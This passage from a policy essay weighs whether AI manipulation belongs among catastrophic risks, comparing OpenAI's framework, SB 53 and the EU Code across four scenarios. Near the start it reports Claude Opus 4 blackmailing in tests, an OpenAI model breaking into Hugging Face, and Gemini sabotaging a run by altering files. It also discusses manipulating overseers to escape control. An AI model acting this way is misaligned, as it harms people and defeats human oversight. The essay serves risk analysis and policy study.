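Models might also have been role-playing in what they took to be fiction. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. This suggests that artificial scenarios could understate the problem. But Anthropic acknowledges that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect what produced its behaviour.

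### Would a model need to manipulate anyone?

A model that is good enough at hacking may not need persuasion. OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Gemini carried out its sabotage in the simulation by altering files, after concluding that open resistance would fail. On this view, the cybersecurity category already covers the danger, and money spent on persuasion tests would be better spent on securing the servers.

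This is a strong objection to treating manipulation of overseers as a separate catastrophic risk. It is a weaker reason to ignore such manipulation, because a technical attack usually has to stay hidden. Gemini's altered run would have achieved nothing if its status report had been honest, since the team could have run the job again.

The balance may also shift toward manipulation as companies improve their technical controls. They can fix flaws they find in a monitoring system, but they cannot make its operator impossible to persuade, and would not want to, because she has to be able to change her mind when the evidence changes. They can make sure she gets that evidence from somewhere other than the model. Until technical controls are much better than they are now, though, a model trying to escape would probably get past the software more easily than the staff.

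## Is manipulation a catastrophic risk or a diffuse social harm?

A model that talks its supervisor into ignoring an alarm and a chatbot that nudges millions of voters are both manipulating people, but they have little else in common. Anyone who gives a single verdict on manipulation will probably be wrong about one of them. Particular cases are easier to judge, such as these four:

1. A foreign government runs a chatbot campaign that swings a close national election.
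2. A hostile group uses a model to study one official who controls weapons or a power grid, then to pressure her until she gives an order that kills people.
3. Over a year, popular chatbots worsen the mental health of many of their users, although nobody intends it.
4. Automated fraud takes more than $1 billion from a large number of victims.

### Four scenarios under three definitions

The table shows whether each scenario counts under OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU Code's entry on harmful manipulation, and gives the wording that decides each result.

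| Scenario | OpenAI's criteria | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swung election | No, unless OpenAI counts what the new government does: "death or grave injury" or economic damage | No: swaying voters is not on the list of conduct | Yes: "large populations" |
| Pressured official | Doubtful: tests must "closely track" the harm | Only if an unsupervised model threatens her: "extortion" | Yes: "high-stakes decision-makers" |
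| Worsening mental health | Probably not: "instantaneous or irremediable" | No: "single incident" | Probably not under this entry: "strategic" |
| Mass fraud | No: "hundreds of billions of dollars" | No: "single incident" | Probably: "deception" and "large populations" |

A manipulated election doesn't immediately kill anyone or destroy property. But the new government might start a war or wreck the economy, and OpenAI's plausibility criterion requires only "a causal pathway" to severe harm, without specifying how direct it must be. A biological attack also depends on human choices. However, a terrorist who asks a model about pathogens already wants to kill people, whereas a manipulated election would lead to deaths only after voters and ministers made a series of separate decisions.

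The case of the pressured official comes closest to the usual idea of a catastrophe, since one order can black out a region within minutes. It has trouble meeting OpenAI's criterion that a risk be measurable, because no company can test a model on real ministers. But a company could run a more realistic test than anyone has so far by having a model call an engineer during a grid operator's emergency drill and try to get them to disconnect a city.

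In California, the answer depends on how the model pressures the official. The state's penal code treats obtaining an official act through threats as extortion, so an unsupervised model that blackmailed the official could meet SB 53's definition if more than 50 people died. If the model deceived or flattered her instead, the same blackout would probably not count. Blackmail directed by an intelligence officer would not count under that provision either, because the model would be supervised.

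The mental health scenario could meet OpenAI's severity threshold more easily than the election scenario. At a hypothetical rate of one additional suicide per 100,000 users, an assistant with 500 million users would cause 5,000 deaths. But these deaths would accumulate slowly, and the company could change the model within about a month of noticing the problem, so the total harm would be neither sudden nor beyond remedy. Each death would still be immediate and permanent, so the classification depends on whether the outcome is the total or the individual death.

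In the EU Code, the word "strategic" probably excludes unintended harm of this kind from the manipulation entry. The final text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists public mental health only among its further examples, so a company could consider the scenario and conclude that it is not specific to the most advanced models. The company would still have to report a death linked to its model within 10 days.

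The mass fraud is close to the kind of harm SB 53 was written for, but the law doesn't cover it because the victims lose their money in separate thefts. OpenAI's threshold is more than a hundred times the loss from the fraud.

OpenAI's one stated reason for dropping persuasion is that it does not fit the criteria, but these scenarios fail different criteria. A better test might add the scenario of the pressured official to OpenAI's list, but no test could do that for a $1 billion fraud.

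The word "risk" is also ambiguous. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) notes that people use it for both an unwanted event and the cause of one. A biological attack is an event, while manipulation is a way of causing events, so it fits awkwardly on a list of disasters. But this can't fully explain why some lists omit manipulation, because loss of control is also a cause and most lists include it.

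### The case for including it

The argument from scale is stronger than the number of conversations alone suggests. Ten thousand canvassers have different opinions and blind spots, some of which cancel out. A model with a slant pushes everyone it talks to in the same direction, and this can happen without anyone intending it.

A campaign's bot lacks the audience to exploit scale. Popular assistants have a large enough audience, but their makers compete and may slant them in different directions. Scale is therefore a stronger reason to worry about the makers of popular assistants, and about anyone who can secretly influence how those assistants are trained, than about campaigns that rent a model.

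Supporters of inclusion also point to lasting damage. Opinions drift back, but a government that won narrowly through manipulation can rewrite electoral rules or appoint judges who serve for decades. Mowshowitz's argument that people may not want to undo what a model has persuaded them to do also applies here. Even a failed manipulation campaign could do harm if the losing side believed it had worked.

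That last point also counts against the supporters. A widely publicised warning that AI can steer elections gives losers a reason to reject an honest result, so officials who exaggerate the danger would cause some of the damage themselves. None of the persuasion trials measured trust in elections or courts, so there is little evidence on how large either effect would be.

The EU Code's examples of risks also include concentration of power. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent to the European commissioner for technology while experts were still drafting the Code, describes a scenario in which the providers of the most influential models adopt more extreme political positions or facilitate election manipulation. It says the consequences "could deeply disrupt Europe's economy and democracy".

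Newspaper owners have long had a version of this power, but anyone can buy the paper and see its slant. Outsiders can look for slant in a chatbot in much the same way, by asking it questions, but they cannot see an answer that depends on a year of one user's private conversations.

A risk list is poorly suited to detecting manipulation by the company that fills it in. A chief executive who wants his company's assistant to favour one political party will not report this as a systemic risk. Outside testers might catch it, and the Code usually requires them. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its definition of those risks does not cover this kind of manipulation.

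Manipulation could also help someone cause a catastrophe already on the lists. For example, a terrorist could use a model to talk a laboratory supplier into shipping a restricted pathogen. OpenAI's published example of a biology evaluation covers five stages, from the first idea to the release of a biological agent, and tests whether the model can use tools such as those for ordering materials online. It does not mention testing whether the model could persuade a suspicious supplier.

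Opponents can reasonably answer that OpenAI should add that test to its biology category, which would make a separate manipulation category unnecessary. This change would be useful, but it would require measuring how well the model manipulates people. A company that had done that for biology and cyberattack would lose little by reporting the results under their own heading.

### Catastrophes that build up slowly

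The most ambitious argument for including manipulation is that a diffuse harm can itself become a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. On the decisive route, a sudden event causes the catastrophe, typically the actions of an AI far more intelligent than people. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

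SB 53's "single incident" wording is a legal version of the decisive view. Kasirzadeh attributes the same view to the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees a true existential catastrophe as one decisive moment rather than a series of bad events that add up.

Her main illustration is set in 2040. Fake media and personalised propaganda have polluted public debate, and each successful manipulation makes its target easier to manipulate again. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Because people no longer trust officials or one another, governments cannot restore order or coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

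Manipulation destroys the trust people would need to recover from this disaster, though it does not start it. A diffuse harm could plausibly matter in this way, and a pre-release test of persuasion in a ten-minute conversation would not detect it.

However, the scenario includes so many other harms that readers cannot tell how much manipulation contributes. Mass unemployment, constant surveillance and a blackout across three continents might bring down a society even without manipulative chatbots. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, which a company would need to know to set a limit.

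Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted supply chains and daily life everywhere. This example supports her less than it seems to, since most governments and markets came through the pandemic. The second objection is that nobody could predict how so many small disruptions would interact. She takes this as a reason to monitor them and look for early warning signs. Monitoring makes sense as a research programme, but a company can't base a release decision on a tipping point that nobody has located.

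*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could slowly lose their influence over society's main systems through current trends and incentives, without a hostile AI, a single breakthrough or any other triggering event. This supports the idea of accumulative catastrophe, but it supports a manipulation category less strongly. People who hand decisions to machines because the machines are cheaper have not necessarily been manipulated.

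A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), finds that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption matters because small harms need not add up to a large one if people learn to recognise manipulative chatbots, or if courts and regulators catch up.

Even if the accumulative argument is right, it does not by itself justify a release threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) attributes gradual loss of control to many systems acting together without intent, and concludes that much of the work of managing it would happen downstream of the developer. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control of the kind used against nuclear proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor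 one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when watching for a crisis.

The best theoretical case that manipulation could be catastrophic mostly calls for measures other than testing before release. But Kasirzadeh also warns that separate frameworks leave gaps where risks can build up unnoticed. Developers would be valuable members of any network that monitors for these risks, because they can see conversations that regulators cannot.

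The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* partly provides for this. Signatories must run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life and, with some exceptions, send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. Those updates could show a slow rise in manipulation even if no single result was alarming. A framework that tests only before release would probably miss such a rise.

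### The case against including it

Opponents of listing manipulation as a catastrophic risk can point out that, in the largest trials, a conversation with a model moved opinions on candidates by a few points and opinions on policies by more. The effect on policy opinions had almost disappeared ten months later. No trial has shown that a chatbot changed the result of an election.

These are good reasons to expect less harm from today's models than the most alarming accounts suggest, but lists exist to catch dangers before they happen. OpenAI itself says, in a footnote to the framework that dropped persuasion, that significant safeguards may be necessary against "harms that have never been realized". A better version of the objection is that a more capable future model may well remove the remaining obstacles to making a pathogen, but will not necessarily get people to listen. This is convincing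 for campaign bots, but much less so when the target is an official whose job includes taking calls, or when the persuader is an assistant that people consult every day.

The lack of a single incident also makes laws harder to draft. SB 53's deadlines run from the day a company discovers an incident, and its penalties depend on a clear idea of what counts as one. Under a rule covering a gradual decline in public trust, companies would have no discovery date to count from.

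Legislators can solve part of this problem while still relying on incidents. Under the Code, a company that has several similar serious incidents close together may put them in one report, which must include any relevant patterns found through monitoring, such as aggregate data on near misses. Regulators could learn of a thousand similar frauds this way, but not of the decline in trust, so the objection still holds for that harm.

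A third objection is that there is no agreed test for manipulation, so listing it produces paperwork. OpenAI's manipulation entry for regulators, which has no tier, is good evidence for this. The usual answer is that tests for other risks were also immature when companies first listed them, and that listing manipulation gave companies and the European Commission a reason to develop tests for it. Google DeepMind's trials show that large studies are possible, but not that an odds ratio from an imaginary investment can be linked to severe harm. Until someone makes that link, any threshold will be partly arbitrary.

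Propaganda is also much older than AI, and its history supports both sides. In Rwanda in 1994, radio broadcasts urged listeners to kill their Tutsi neighbours, so mass persuasion can contribute to deaths on a scale that exceeds OpenAI's severity bar. But the broadcasters did this without AI, and militias and officials organised much of the killing. AI could add skilled, patient conversation in any language at very low cost, which is new by OpenAI's own test of scale and price. No ethical trial could measure whether this would make mass violence more likely, so the effect is unknown.

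The most serious of these objections is that letting governments police persuasion is dangerous. A regulator who can label an argument as distortion can use that label against the opposition, and a government that came to power through manipulation would have strong reason to do so. Companies might also make their models refuse all political questions, which would deprive people of useful answers and leave less careful developers to provide them.

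Careful design can reduce this danger. A test could ask a model to argue both sides of the same proposition and set its limit by how far people's views shift in either direction. Regulators would then see how persuasive the model is without judging any opinion. Safeguards would still be open to abuse, because a company whose model exceeds the limit has to decide which arguments to restrict, and a government that dislikes the result can put pressure on it. A regulator that required safeguards only against fraud, impersonation and undisclosed sponsors would have far less room for abuse. But this would leave honest, very persuasive arguments unrestricted, which supporters of a strict limit may find hard to accept.

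### Do other laws handle it better?

OpenAI's statement that persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" is a claim about how well other measures work, so readers can check it scenario by scenario. The table omits the EU Code, which requires signatories to assess manipulation before release.

| Scenario | What would act | On whom | Does it reach the model's developer before release? |
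|---|---|---|---|
| Swung election | Bans on foreign election spending, deepfake laws, developers' bans on political campaigning | The campaign and its accounts, mostly once it has started | No |
| Pressured official | Laws on espionage and extortion, security rules at her workplace | The manipulator afterwards, the workplace in advance | Only through SB 53, and only for extortion by an unsupervised model |
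| Worsening mental health | Lawsuits, California's companion chatbot laws, Article 5 of the AI Act | The company that runs the chatbot | Partly, if the developer runs the chatbot or Article 5 applies |
| Mass fraud | Fraud law, banks' checks on payments, Article 5 | Mostly the fraudster, after the theft | Partly, in the EU, through Article 5 |

The claim holds up best for mental health. An injured user or her family can sue, and California's SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to plan for the risk of suicide before anyone is hurt. These rules also suit the problem because much of the harm comes from how a product keeps people talking. They work less well when a chatbot makes millions of people slightly lonelier, because no court can identify who would have been fine without it.

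Fraud victims usually find out that their money is gone, and banks and police have long experience with scams. But the criminals may be in another country, and prosecuting them does not change the model they used. A developer that makes its model refuse to write scams will reduce thefts, and it does not need a catastrophic risk list to do so.

Other laws are weakest on elections. A foreign intelligence service will ignore a spending ban and lie about its accounts, and deepfake laws do not cover a chatbot that argues without impersonating anyone. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections, but it covers a model's developer only if the developer runs such a service. This leaves the developer's own monitoring as the remaining safeguard.

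OpenAI has to show that monitoring works for its Tracked Categories. It chooses how to measure each safeguard, sets a level of effectiveness that the safeguard must reach, and can claim that monitors will catch malicious users before the harm becomes unacceptably large. OpenAI also relies on monitoring for persuasion, but since it moved persuasion out of the Tracked Categories, the framework no longer requires it to show that monitoring and its other measures against persuasion are adequate.

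It is unclear how much protection that duty gave. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework does not guarantee mitigation even for the risks it covers. If they are right, adding persuasion would mainly have obliged OpenAI to publish its results.

Workplace rules are probably the best protection for the pressured official. A rule that two people must confirm any order to shut down part of a grid, for example, works against human manipulators as well as machines, whichever model the attacker uses. But the people who write these rules need to know how persuasive models have become, and developers are in the best position to tell them before attackers find out.

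Monitoring also assumes that the developer can see how people use its model. It can when they connect to its servers, but someone who downloads the model can run it privately and remove many of its safeguards. The developer then cannot close accounts or correct copies already in use. In the cases of the election and the pressured official, the manipulator may be a government with its own computers, so assessing the model before publishing its weights may be the developer's last chance to do anything about the risk.
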